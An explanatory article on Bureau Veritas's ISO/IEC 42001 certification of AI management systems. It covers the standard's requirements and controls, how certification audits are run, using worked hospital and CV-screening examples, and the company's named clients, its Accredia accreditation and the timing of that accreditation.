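# Bureau Veritas's ISO/IEC 42001 certification of AI management systems

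## What ISO/IEC 42001 asks of an organisation

Bureau Veritas, a French testing, inspection and certification company, audits how organisations manage artificial intelligence (AI) and certifies those that meet ISO/IEC 42001. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. It applies to organisations of any size and sector that develop, provide or use AI, so both the firm that builds a diagnostic tool and a hospital that buys it can seek certification. Certification is not a legal requirement, according to Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026), the company's introduction to the service.

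Bureau Veritas was founded in 1828. Bureau Veritas (2026) reports 82,000 employees in 140 countries. Its shares trade on Euronext Paris, and it belongs to the CAC 40 index of large French companies. Besides certifying management systems, it does inspections and laboratory testing. In September 2026 it announced that it wants to triple its AI revenue to one billion euros by 2030, according to La Télé's *Bureau Veritas affiche une hausse de 10,1 % de ses ventes* (2026).

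### Management systems

A management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records that an organisation uses to set objectives and check that it meets them. Companies have long run such systems for quality (under ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same form to AI, as an AI management system (AIMS). These standards share clause numbers, clause titles and core definitions, so an organisation that already follows one of them can add the AI requirements to its existing system.

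A cycle known as plan-do-check-act underlies them all, and NSAI, the Irish standards authority, describes it as the foundation of all ISO management system standards. The organisation plans by setting objectives and finding the resources to reach them. It then runs its processes as planned, checks the results against the objectives, and acts on whatever fell short, so that the next round starts from a corrected plan. The cycle improves performance against objectives, most of which the organisation chooses itself. ISO (2023) accordingly presents the standard as a way to manage AI risks and opportunities across an organisation rather than to examine the details of particular applications.

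### The requirements in order

*ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an explainer from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes that any organisation that wants certification must implement the standard's requirements, which are in clauses 4 to 10. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the international text without deviations.

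**Context and scope (clause 4).** The organisation identifies the laws that bind it, the intended purpose of its AI systems, and the expectations of customers, regulators and others with a stake. It must also decide whether climate change is a relevant issue. It determines its role for each system, for example as the producer who builds it, the provider who supplies it or the customer who uses it, because the role affects which requirements and controls apply. It then defines the scope of the management system in writing. A large company may limit the scope to a single subsidiary or department. That part then counts as "the organisation" under the standard, and the people who run it count as its top management.

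**Leadership (clause 5).** Top management must adopt an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, gives a framework for setting objectives, and commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. It must also name who ensures that the system conforms to the standard and who reports to top management on the system's performance.

**Planning (clause 6).** This clause contains the risk and impact assessments, which are covered in the next part. It also requires the organisation to set AI objectives and to plan the work, resources, person responsible, deadline and method of evaluation for each. The objectives must be measurable "if practicable".

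**Support (clause 7).** People whose work affects AI performance need suitable education, training or experience, and the organisation must keep evidence of it. Staff must know the AI policy and the consequences of not meeting the management system's requirements. The clause also covers document control, including version numbers, storage and disposal.

**Operation (clause 8)** requires the organisation to carry out what it planned. It implements its chosen controls, monitors whether they work, manages changes, and controls the relevant products and services it buys in. It repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and when someone proposes a significant change.

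Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires the organisation to decide what to measure, how and when. The organisation must also audit itself at planned intervals, using auditors chosen for objectivity. Top management must review the audit findings, trends in monitoring results and past failures.

**Improvement (clause 10).** When the organisation finds a nonconformity (an unmet requirement), it must correct the problem, look for the cause, check whether the same fault exists elsewhere, and later review whether the remedy worked. It keeps records of each step.

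### Risk assessment and impact assessment

The standard requires two assessments that overlap enough to be confused with each other. The first, the AI risk assessment, starts from the organisation's own objectives. The organisation identifies risks that could help or hinder those objectives, estimates the consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood of each, and assigns each risk a level. It compares these levels with criteria it has set in advance to separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and ranks the risks for treatment. Repeated assessments must produce consistent, valid and comparable results.

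In the AI system impact assessment, the organisation determines how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies, taking into account the technical and social setting and the applicable jurisdictions. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests examining areas such as fairness, health, financial consequences and human rights, and draws attention to groups such as children, workers, and elderly or impaired people.

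Suppose a hospital buys software that flags suspicious chest scans so that it can report results faster. In its risk assessment, the hospital might consider how likely the software is to miss more tumours after a scanner upgrade, and what that would mean for the hospital and its patients. In its impact assessment, it might find that the software performs worse on kinds of patients who were rare in the training data. That finding matters to those patients even if the hospital meets its objective of faster reporting on average.

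The two assessments overlap, because the risk assessment must also consider consequences for individuals and societies, and the organisation may use the impact assessment to do so. Their outcomes differ more clearly. A risk above the organisation's threshold leads to treatment, while the organisation must document the result of an impact assessment and then "consider" it in its risk assessment. The organisation also decides whether anyone outside sees that result, so the standard gives the patients in the example no right to read what the hospital concluded about them.

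Accredia, Italy's national accreditation body, gives this assessment more weight than the clause itself does. In its *Circolare tecnica DC N° 08/2026* (2026), Accredia describes an assessment that can show that every phase of the life cycle safeguards the rights and freedoms of the people affected. It expects certification bodies to examine above all how an organisation governs the protection of those rights. Organisations that want a fuller method can use ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a separate guidance standard with an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001.

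### Controls and the statement of applicability

After ranking its risks, the organisation chooses how to treat them. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as a policy, a review step or a technical device. Annex A of the standard lists 38 reference controls in nine subject areas.

| Subject area | Controls | What one of them requires |
|---|---|---|
| Policies related to AI | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
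| Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | Document the data resources that a system uses |
| Assessing impacts | 4 | Assess and document potential effects on society |
| AI system life cycle | 9 | Document a deployment plan and meet set requirements before deployment |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Define a process for recording where data came from |
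| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use within the system's intended uses |
| Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the organisation, suppliers, partners and customers |

An organisation need not apply all 38 controls. It determines which controls it needs to treat its risks, checks them against Annex A for any necessary ones it has missed, and adds its own where the list falls short. A statement of applicability sets out the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. The hospital, which trains no models, might leave out some of the development controls and explain that it found no need for them in its risk assessment. Designated managers must then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

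Two organisations can therefore both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 while applying different controls. Anyone who wants to know what an organisation has committed to needs its statement of applicability as well as its certificate, but the standard requires the organisation to make the necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Its heading labels it "normative", the ISO term for a binding part of a standard, but the guidance describes what organisations "should" or "can" do. An organisation must consider the guidance when it implements its controls, but may modify it or replace it with its own method. It need not justify in the statement of applicability which parts it followed.

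### A required process and a numerical limit

Control A.6.2.4, for example, requires the organisation to define and document measures for verifying and validating its AI system, and to "specify criteria for their use". The guidance adds that the organisation should evaluate the system against these criteria, which can include acceptable error rates, but neither the control nor the guidance specifies a rate.

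The guidance on a neighbouring control, about monitoring systems in operation, comes closest to a number. It offers the example of an organisation that picks the F1 score as its measure and then sets the value that its system should reach. The F1 score combines two kinds of mistake in one figure between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP stands for true positives (tumours that the software correctly flags), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (missed tumours). If the software finds 80 of 100 tumours and raises 20 false alarms, its score is 160 / 200, or 0.8. One hospital might set its minimum at 0.8 and another at 0.95. Both have defined and documented a criterion, and the control doesn't specify which minimum is better. An auditor can still ask how the figure follows from the hospital's risk and impact assessments, and a law or a contract may impose a stricter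 one. If the standard itself set a numerical limit, such as no more than five missed tumours in a hundred, the first hospital's software would fail regardless of its documentation, because it misses 20.

Bureau Veritas' description of its service, *ISO 42001:2023*, lists "robust testing against misuse and adversarial inputs" (inputs designed to make a model fail) among the safeguards that certification puts into operation, but no control in Annex A names such testing. An organisation could well choose it as a verification measure, and a developer of a widely used model would have good reason to, but the choice depends on the organisation's own risk assessment. Bureau Veritas sells direct testing of AI systems as part of a separate audit, which it launched with Amazon Web Services in April 2026 (Bureau Veritas, 2026).

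### Certification and accreditation

ISO writes standards but does not certify organisations against them. It defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body itself operates according to international standards.

A certification body such as Bureau Veritas audits an organisation and certifies its AI management system. A national accreditation body, such as Accredia, assesses the certification body against the rules for certification bodies and accredits it to certify against ISO/IEC 42001. Other national accreditation bodies evaluate the accreditation body, and a 2008 regulation makes this evaluation compulsory in Europe.

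For that last check, according to European co-operation for Accreditation's *Peer evaluation*, a team from other countries' accreditation bodies reviews an accreditation body's documents, visits its office and watches its assessors at work. A council of members then decides whether to recognise that body. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated has run the worldwide arrangement for mutual recognition since 1 January 2026, when it took over from two older bodies, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). At each level, the evaluators examine the competence and impartiality of the level below. Only the certification body's auditors deal with the organisation that runs the AI, and they audit its management system.

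Accreditation is also optional for the certification bodies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO says an unaccredited body is not necessarily disreputable, but no accreditation body has confirmed its competence to audit against the standard.

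## How a certification audit is carried out

Two standards govern how a certification body audits an AI management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certifying any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, reprints most clauses of both standards in a checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

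Bureau Veritas publishes a general description of its certification process and some contract terms, but no audit procedure specific to AI. Outsiders must therefore rely mostly on the two standards that Accredia requires accredited bodies to follow to learn how its ISO/IEC 42001 audits work. Bureau Veritas announced its ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in July 2026. Before it was accredited, it was not formally required to follow either standard in its ISO/IEC 42001 work, but it may well have used the same procedures because it already sold accredited certification against other standards under ISO/IEC 17021-1.

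A hypothetical firm sells a CV-screening tool in the European Union and the United Kingdom and wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The tool ranks job applicants for employers, using a model the firm trained itself. Forty of the firm's people work on the tool at some point in its life cycle.

### Application and scope

The firm's application gives the scope it wants, its sites, its legal obligations and any outsourced work that affects conformity. The firm must also disclose whether a consultant helped with the management system and, if so, who. The certification body checks that it has enough information and the right competence for the job. It then either accepts the application or declines it and explains why.

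An organisation can choose a narrow scope, but ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to ensure that the scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them. If the CV firm wanted to certify its customer support team but not the people who train the model, the certification body should object, since much of the risk to applicants arises in training. If the tool runs on another company's servers, the firm's risk assessment has to cover that dependence too.

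The certification body also identifies the client's role, which affects the length of the audit. The CV firm is an AI producer, a reseller of the tool would be a provider, and an employer who buys it is a user (also called a "customer" in the standards). The firm would be both a producer and a user if it screened its own applicants with the tool.

Bureau Veritas' *The certification process*, which covers all its management system certifications, lists an optional pre-audit before the formal stages. In it, the company evaluates the client's system against specific requirements of the standard and reports its findings. ISO/IEC 42006 tightly limits this for AI management systems. Before the audit, a certification body may settle the scope and check whether the client is ready, but it may not do anything that amounts to an extra audit or leads to advice. Bureau Veritas may well handle these clients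 differently from how the general document describes.

### Audit time

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 contains a table of minimum starting times, in auditor days of eight hours. The draft Japanese edition, JSA's *ＡＩマネジメントシステムの審査及び認証を提供する機関に対する要求事項*, from the Japanese Standards Association, reproduces it without technical changes. The certification body counts the people under the client's control who are involved in the AI life cycle, on all shifts, with part-timers in proportion to their hours. These are some of the rows:

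| People in the AI life cycle | Producer | Provider | User | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| 426–625 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 22.0 |
| 8,501–10,700 | 28.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 37.5 |

Under the standard, the headcount includes contract staff but not external service providers. However, the American accounting firm Sensiba advises clients in *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* to include third-party vendors as well, which would lengthen some audits.

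The certification body then adjusts the starting figure for five factors: the number of regulatory frameworks, AI systems, high-risk or sensitive AI systems, third-party contracts, and controls in the statement of applicability. Annex B offers two ways to do this, and Accredia requires the certification body to choose between them according to risk.

**Option A adds days for each factor.** The CV firm starts at 8.5 days. A second regulatory framework adds 1.0. A high-risk system adds between 0.5 and 2.0, and the certification body might settle on 1.0 for a tool that affects people's chances of getting work. Each third-party contract beyond the fifth adds 0.1, as does each control beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. With seven contracts and three extra controls, the sum is:

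8.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 11.0 auditor days

**Option B changes the starting figure by a percentage.** The certification body scores the client from 1 to 3 on each of two business factors and three AI factors. Suppose the CV firm scores 2 for working in a regulated business and 3 for its additional controls, for a business total of 5. It also scores 1 for having few AI systems, 3 for a high-risk use and 2 for moderate reliance on suppliers, for an AI total of 6. The standard suggests an increase of 10% to 50% for this combination, so the audit would take about 9.4 to 12.8 days.

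The certification body's judgement within that range can change the audit by more than three days. Option A only adds time, while option B can also reduce it, by up to 30% for a client with low scores on both sides. Both options are non-binding examples, but the certification body must document its method and apply it consistently.

Two auditors can split the 11 days, but the total stays the same. Normally at least 70% of the time, or 7.7 days here, should go to auditing the client, in person or remotely, and the rest to planning and writing up. Travel time is extra. Before auditing remotely, a certification body must analyse the risks, and it must not go ahead if they would make the audit unreliable.

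### The audit team

The audit team as a whole, rather than each auditor, must know the client's AI technology and line of business. For the CV firm, the team must understand language processing and recruitment, along with bias, data quality, impact assessment and the relevant law. A technical expert can join the team to advise it, but works under an auditor's direction and cannot act as an auditor.

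ISO/IEC 42006 sets a minimum for each auditor:

- education or training equivalent to university level;
- four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits;
- supervised experience, within the last five years, of at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

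One year of AI work is not much experience, and the field changes so quickly that older experience can be of limited use. Accredia addressed this in a circular in February 2026, after pilot projects with certification bodies. It expects these bodies to consider whether an auditor's experience is relevant to current technologies, risks and methods, such as machine learning and the management of training data and bias. The auditor must have gained this experience continuously, under what Accredia calls modern paradigms of AI. The circular sets no minimum number of years of its own.

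Accredia says an auditor's training certificates should come with a programme and a duration that fit the subject. The certification body must show that the syllabus was adequate and that the training worked, using tests or simulated audits. Teaching, scientific research or work on standards committees can replace course certificates. Accredia considers it crucial for the certification body to know whether its auditors can tell producers, providers and users apart and judge how each role affects the requirements.

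A team leader needs further experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period ending in December 2027, three information security audits can count in place of the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The CV firm's team leader could therefore have mostly information security auditing experience, but would still need the year of AI work.

The certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, or carry out their internal audits, whatever those audits are called. It may hire individual external auditors, but ISO/IEC 42006 forbids it to outsource the audit to another organisation. The client learns who the auditors are beforehand and can object to them.

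### Stage 1: documents and readiness

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mostly review documents. At the CV firm these would include the AI policy, the scope, the statement of applicability, the risk assessment with its criteria, and the impact assessment for the screening tool. The auditors would also look at the firm's plans for internal audits and management reviews. Bureau Veritas describes its stage 1 as an assessment of readiness, including the client's understanding of the standard, the scope of its system and its internal audits.

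Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold confidential material, such as source code or raw data. The CV firm, for example, might refuse to show real applicants' CVs. The certification body then has to decide whether it can audit the system adequately from other evidence, such as records of where the data came from and how the firm checked the data. If it can't, the audit does not go ahead until the two sides agree on some form of access.

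The auditors write a report on stage 1 and point out anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. For example, if the firm's impact assessment covers women and older applicants but omits disabled people, whom the firm's own procedure lists, the firm can correct this before the auditors return. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no fixed interval between the stages, but the certification body must consider how long the client needs to resolve such concerns.

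Under its *Technical Terms and Conditions for Certification Services* (2024), Bureau Veritas may postpone stage 2 at the client's expense if the client has booked the two stages back to back and the stage 1 results are not good enough.

### Stage 2: how the system works in practice

In stage 2, the auditors check that the management system works and that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Their methods must include interviews, observation and a review of documents and records.

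At the CV firm, the auditors might ask the managing director about the AI policy and the last management review. They could ask the lead data scientist how the team selects training data and who can stop a release, then ask a junior engineer the second question to see whether the answers match. They could ask a support worker what happens when an employer reports that the tool has rejected a good candidate. They might also watch the team prepare an update.

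The auditors cannot check every record, so they sample. If the firm released 12 versions of its model during the year, they might pick four and trace each one from the proposed change through the data records and test results to the approval and release. They might also take six of 30 complaints to see how the firm handled them, and five customer contracts to see who is responsible for monitoring the tool. Neither standard fixes the sample size, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires only that the sampling be "appropriate".

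A sample can miss a fault. If three of the 12 releases skipped a required test and the auditors choose four releases at random, the probability that they see none of the three is:

(9/12) × (8/11) × (7/10) × (6/9) ≈ 0.25

They would miss the problem about one time in four. Experienced auditors don't choose purely at random, and might pick a release that followed a change of data supplier or was made under deadline pressure. Even so, the team leader must tell the client at the closing meeting that the evidence is uncertain because it comes from a sample, and the written report must include a disclaimer saying so.

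The auditors also have to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal obligations. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". At the CV firm, they would look for a working process to identify and follow discrimination law, but would not rule on whether the tool complies with it.

### Nonconformities

When the auditors find an unmet requirement, they record the requirement and the evidence, and discuss both with the client. They may not suggest the cause or a solution, because that would be close to consulting. If the auditors and the client cannot resolve a disagreement about the finding, the team leader records it and refers it to the certification body.

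The auditors then grade each nonconformity as major or minor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. Several minor nonconformities about the same requirement can count as a major one if together they show that the system is failing.

Suppose that one of the four releases at the CV firm lacks a signed approval, but the test results are on file and the manager remembers the decision. This would probably be a minor nonconformity, because the process otherwise works. Now suppose that the firm's procedure requires it to compare the tool's results for men and women before every release, and the auditors find no such comparison for any of the four. This would be a major nonconformity, because the firm has been releasing the tool without applying its own written control against discrimination.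 Two missing approvals out of four would be harder to grade, and competent auditors might disagree.

The client has to analyse the cause of each nonconformity and respond with a correction, which repairs the fault, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. For the major finding, the firm could run the missing comparison on the version now in use, then change its release software so that no version can go out without one. The certification body must verify these measures before certifying the firm. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to review and accept the client's plan, so the firm could receive its certificate while the approval process still needs work.

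Bureau Veritas charges for a special follow-up visit after a major nonconformity, and for time spent reviewing the client's proposed remedies for major or minor nonconformities. In its terms for clients in Singapore, Bureau Veritas (2022) also promises not to certify until the client fully meets the necessary requirements, and issues the final report only after the client has completed all agreed corrective actions. Read literally, these conditions are stricter than the general rule for minor nonconformities. The terms do not mention AI.

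### The certification decision

The audit team recommends whether to certify, but people who did not take part in the audit must make the decision. They review the report, the nonconformities and the client's responses, and can ask the auditors for more information. Bureau Veritas' *Information on Certification Process* (2023) describes an independent technical committee that does this. The committee is part of Bureau Veritas, so it is independent of the audit team but not of the company.

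ISO/IEC 42006 requires whoever reviews the audit report to meet the same technical criteria as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge if someone else has done the review. The signed certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. It must also make clear that it does not authorise the client to label products, processes or services, so the CV firm could not put a certification mark on its tool.

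### The three-year cycle

A certificate lasts for up to three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year except the year of recertification, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. These audits do not have to cover the whole system, but each one includes a review of the client's internal audits and management review, its handling of complaints, any changes, and its response to earlier nonconformities.

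Surveillance audits should take about a third of the initial audit time each year, or about 3.7 days for the CV firm, and longer if the system has changed. They also involve less independent review. If the team leader's conclusion is positive, the certification body can maintain the certificate without a separate decision. A major nonconformity, or anything else that might lead to suspension, requires a review by someone who did not take part in the audit.

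For high-risk or sensitive AI systems, Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to agree with the client on extra surveillance of the client's own monitoring. The two can choose measurements that would trigger a closer look. The CV firm, for example, might agree to report when the gap between the rates at which the tool shortlists men and women exceeds a set size. The certification body would then assess whether it needs to do more before the next planned audit. The standard does not prescribe the measurement or the size of the gap.

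Clients must report major changes to their organisation or management system without delay. The certification body can audit at short notice to investigate a complaint or a change. It must suspend the certificate if, for example, the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses a scheduled audit. Suspensions usually last no more than six months. If the problem remains after that, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope.

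Before the three years are up, the certification body audits the whole system again, taking into account the surveillance reports and any complaints. This should take at least two-thirds as long as a new initial audit, or about 7.3 days if the CV firm has not changed. A new stage 1 may be necessary after a significant change, such as a new law on automated hiring. The client must resolve any major nonconformity before the old certificate expires. If the client misses that date, the certification body has six months to complete the outstanding work and restore the certificate. After that, it must repeat at least stage 2.

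## How the service began, its certified clients and its accreditation

Bureau Veritas began certifying AI management systems some time between December 2023, when the standard came out, and the spring of 2025. It appears not to have announced the service's launch. The earliest dated evidence is a news item of 21 May 2025, Bureau Veritas' *BV Dubai ISO Certification to Dubai Police* (2025). The audit must have taken place before then, but the company gives no date for it.

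The group's web page on ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not narrow down when the service began, because Bureau Veritas dates the page 27 January 2026, eight months after the Dubai award. Bureau Veritas did issue a press release when it launched its separate audit of AI systems. The difference may be because certification was already familiar work for the company. Bureau Veritas' *How will your Certificate change?* lists more than 20 other standards and schemes against which it certified management systems in Italy alone.

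### Three named clients

Three organisations are publicly known to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from Bureau Veritas: Dubai Police, the Italian telecoms operator Fastweb and the Finnish digital development company Siili Solutions. The true number is probably higher, since many companies never publicise their certificates.

Bureau Veritas announced on 21 May 2025 that its Dubai office had awarded Dubai Police an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate during the World Police Summit. The company praised the force's "world-class AI governance practices" but did not give the certificate's scope, number or period of validity. A police force might use AI for anything from planning shifts to identifying suspects, and an organisation can have a single department certified under the standard. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the certificate covers the systems that matter most to people in Dubai.

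**Fastweb (7 July 2025).** Fastweb publishes its certificate, so much more is known. *Certificate of Conformity N°IT343953* (Bureau Veritas, 2025) gives an audit date of 21 June 2025 and is valid from 7 July 2025 to 6 July 2028. It covers Fastweb's Milan headquarters and an operating unit in Ponte San Pietro, near Bergamo, and its scope includes Fastweb's own language model. Fastweb was already a client, and its information security certificate from Bureau Veritas gives an original certification date of September 2010.

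**Siili Solutions (15 October 2025).** Siili (2025) announced its certificate two days after receiving it and named Bureau Veritas Certification Finland as the auditor. It describes itself as the first listed company in Finland known to have one. It also reports that the auditors found no major nonconformities, which is better than certification requires, since a client may fix them before the decision. Siili does not mention minor nonconformities, so there may have been some.

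Siili is open about its commercial reasons for seeking certification. Its head of technology expects the certificate to help the company win AI projects, especially in the public sector and regulated industries, and its head of information security presents it as preparation for EU regulation. Bureau Veritas later used Siili in its marketing. The client testimonial *How ISO 42001 Helps Organizations Build Trust in AI* (March 2026) reports that Siili's customers increasingly expect clarity about how the company uses AI. Both companies benefit from a favourable account, and neither describes a specific change that Siili made to an AI system because of the audit.

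Bureau Veritas presents Dubai Police and Fastweb as business cases on its service page. The three certificates came from offices in three countries, which matters for accreditation.

### How Accredia assesses a certification body

On 13 July 2026, Accredia extended the accreditation of Bureau Veritas Certification Holding SAS Italy Branch to ISO/IEC 42001. *Delibera del Comitato Settoriale di Accreditamento Certificazione e Ispezione* (2026) records the decision but not what Accredia's assessors found at Bureau Veritas or which client's audit they watched.

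The general procedure is public, however. Accredia set it out in its circular of February 2026, and the amount of work depends on what accreditation the applicant already holds:

| Applicant's existing accreditation | Document review | Visit to its offices | Witnessed audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| For management systems, under ISO/IEC 17021-1 | 1 person-day | 2 person-days | 1 |
| Only for other kinds of work | 1 person-day | 3 person-days | 1 |
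| None | 1 person-day | 4 person-days | 1 |

The top row applies to Bureau Veritas because its Italian branch was already accredited for other management system standards. Accredia had therefore assessed the branch's general arrangements for impartiality, audit reports and certification decisions, but still had to establish whether the branch could certify AI management systems.

For the document review, the applicant sends Accredia its checklists and instructions for audit teams, its procedures for calculating audit time and handling a certification file, and its qualification criteria. Accredia also asks for the CVs of the auditors and of the staff who review applications, review audit reports or make the final decision. The assessors can then check the people the applicant has approved against its own criteria.

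In a witnessed audit, Accredia's assessors accompany the certification body's auditors to a client. They can see, for example, whether an auditor notices that an impact assessment leaves out an affected group, which would be hard to judge from a CV. Accredia sets no fixed length for this part and requires only that it be adequate.

Without the witnessed audit, the assessment takes three person-days, much less than the 11 auditor days calculated earlier for a hypothetical 40-person firm, although Accredia builds on what it already knows about the applicant. In one witnessed audit, Accredia also sees only one team at work. It cannot have watched every auditor in a group that has them in many countries, so the assessment mainly tests how the certification body selects and supervises its auditors. Bureau Veritas describes the result as independent approval of its "auditor qualifications, certification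 processes, and management systems". This is a fair summary if readers remember that the approval is based on a sample.

Accredia then visits the certification body's offices at least once a year, but needs to witness only one more audit during each accreditation cycle. It can adjust this schedule according to risk, for reasons that include complaints about the certification body or its clients, a large number of certificates, and widespread demand for the certificate in public tenders. The last two could well apply to ISO/IEC 42001 if the standard becomes a common condition for selling AI.

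### Why an Italian branch holds the accreditation

Bureau Veritas has two legal entities at the same address in Milan. Bureau Veritas Italia S.p.A., an Italian company, issued Fastweb's AI certificate. The other, the Italian branch of the French company Bureau Veritas Certification Holding SAS, is the accredited entity.

The Italian company used to hold the group's Accredia accreditation for management systems, under number 00031. Bureau Veritas says it transferred this accreditation to the branch, under number 02138, to extend its Accredia coverage internationally and give clients more assurance that certificates issued in the European Community would be recognised. Clients kept their contracts, contacts and certificate numbers, and Bureau Veritas Italia S.p.A. remained their supplier. Bureau Veritas does not explain why a branch suits this purpose better than the Italian subsidiary. A likely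 reason is that the French parent is a group-level company for certification, so its accreditation can more easily cover offices outside Italy.

The transfer took some time. Bureau Veritas replaced Fastweb's information security certificate in December 2025, and Bureau Veritas' *Certificato Numero IT337337* (2025) names the branch as the certification body. The company's February 2026 catalogue, *Accreditamenti, Autorizzazioni e Notifiche* (2026), still listed both entities as holders of management system accreditations.

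Accredia can include foreign offices in an accreditation. On the same day as the Bureau Veritas decision, it added a Hamburg office to the accreditation of RINA Services, an Italian competitor. Accredia's entry for Bureau Veritas lists no foreign office, but Accredia notes that the details are in each certification body's own accreditation documents. A Bureau Veritas office in another country may therefore be able to carry out audits for certificates that the Italian branch issues under its accreditation. The new information security certificate would suit this arrangement because it has separate lines for the addresses of the certification body and the local office, although the two addresses are the same in Fastweb's case.

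Belonging to the Bureau Veritas group does not mean an office is covered by the accreditation. Bureau Veritas's July 2026 announcement states that "Bureau Veritas is accredited by Accredia" and mentions its global network of auditors, but does not name the accredited branch. A customer in Helsinki or Dubai could easily assume that any new certificate from the local office is accredited. The customer can find out by checking which legal entity issued the certificate and whether it bears Accredia's mark for ISO/IEC 42001.

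### Certificates issued before the accreditation

The Dubai Police, Fastweb and Siili certificates all predate Accredia's decision. There is good evidence that Fastweb's certificate was unaccredited when Bureau Veritas issued it. Its text names no accreditation body, and seven months later Bureau Veritas did not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the management system accreditations of either Italian entity.

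The evidence is weaker for the other two certificates, held by Dubai Police and Siili. Neither Bureau Veritas nor Siili mentions accreditation when announcing them. Another part of the group could have held an accreditation from a different country, since Bureau Veritas counts more than 70 accreditations worldwide across its certification services. However, the company would have had a good commercial reason to mention an accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and in July 2026 it named only Accredia. All three certificates were probably unaccredited at first, but for Dubai Police and Siili this is inferred from the lack of any mention of accreditation.

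Clients' own descriptions can make it unclear whether their AI certificates are accredited. Fastweb lists its AI certificate alongside more than a dozen others on its web page *Integrated Management System*, where it writes that an "independent certification body internationally accredited" audits it every year. Bureau Veritas held accreditations at the time, but a certification body needs separate accreditation for each standard. Bureau Veritas's accreditation for information security, for example, did not cover AI management.

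Besides leaving the certification body's competence in AI unconfirmed, a lack of accreditation has practical disadvantages:

- The certificate falls outside the international arrangement for mutual recognition.
- A customer that requires an accredited certificate, for example in a tender, can reject it.
- The client may be harder to find in public records. Accredited bodies must send Accredia data on the organisations they certify, and Accredia maintains a database of certificates.

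Accreditation is optional, so its absence doesn't invalidate Fastweb's certificate, which still records Bureau Veritas' own finding of conformity. The auditors may have been as competent and thorough as they would have been a year later. Bureau Veritas Italia S.p.A. was accredited for other management system standards, so Accredia already supervised much of its general auditing practice. But Fastweb's customers had to rely on Bureau Veritas' own judgement of its competence in the AI-specific part of the audit.

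Certification bodies can hardly avoid doing some work before they are accredited, because the accreditation body needs to witness a real audit. BSI, the British standards and certification company, certified KPMG Australia in November 2024, a month before its own accreditation. In *ISO/IEC 42001 Trustworthy Certification in the Age of AI* (2025), SGS, another competitor, lists its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate separately from its first accredited one. Bureau Veritas had a longer interval, of nearly 14 months, between the Dubai announcement and Accredia's decision.

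The accreditation does not automatically apply to certificates that Bureau Veritas had already issued. It is evidence of the Italian branch's competence in July 2026, but weaker evidence about the work of Bureau Veritas Italia S.p.A. in June 2025, and weaker still about the offices in Dubai and Finland. Accredia's circular gives no procedure for bringing older ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under a new accreditation. When Bureau Veritas moved its accreditation to the branch, it promised to reissue certificates free of charge and without a further audit. That offer applied to a list of standards that did not include ISO/IEC 42001, for which Bureau Veritas did not yet have an Accredia accreditation.

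There is no public sign that Bureau Veritas has reissued any of the three certificates as accredited. In April 2026, Fastweb still gave June 2025 as the date of its last AI audit, but that was three months before the accreditation. Fastweb's first surveillance audit was due by July 2026, so Bureau Veritas may have replaced the certificate since then.

### How the timing compares with competitors

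Several competitors were accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 well before Bureau Veritas. A-LIGN, an American cybersecurity compliance company, announced its accreditation almost 21 months earlier (A-LIGN, 2024). BSI followed in December 2024 with accreditation from the Dutch body RvA, and later became the first to gain it from UKAS, the British body (BSI, 2025). The German testing company DEKRA obtained its accreditation from ANAB, an American body (DEKRA, 2025).

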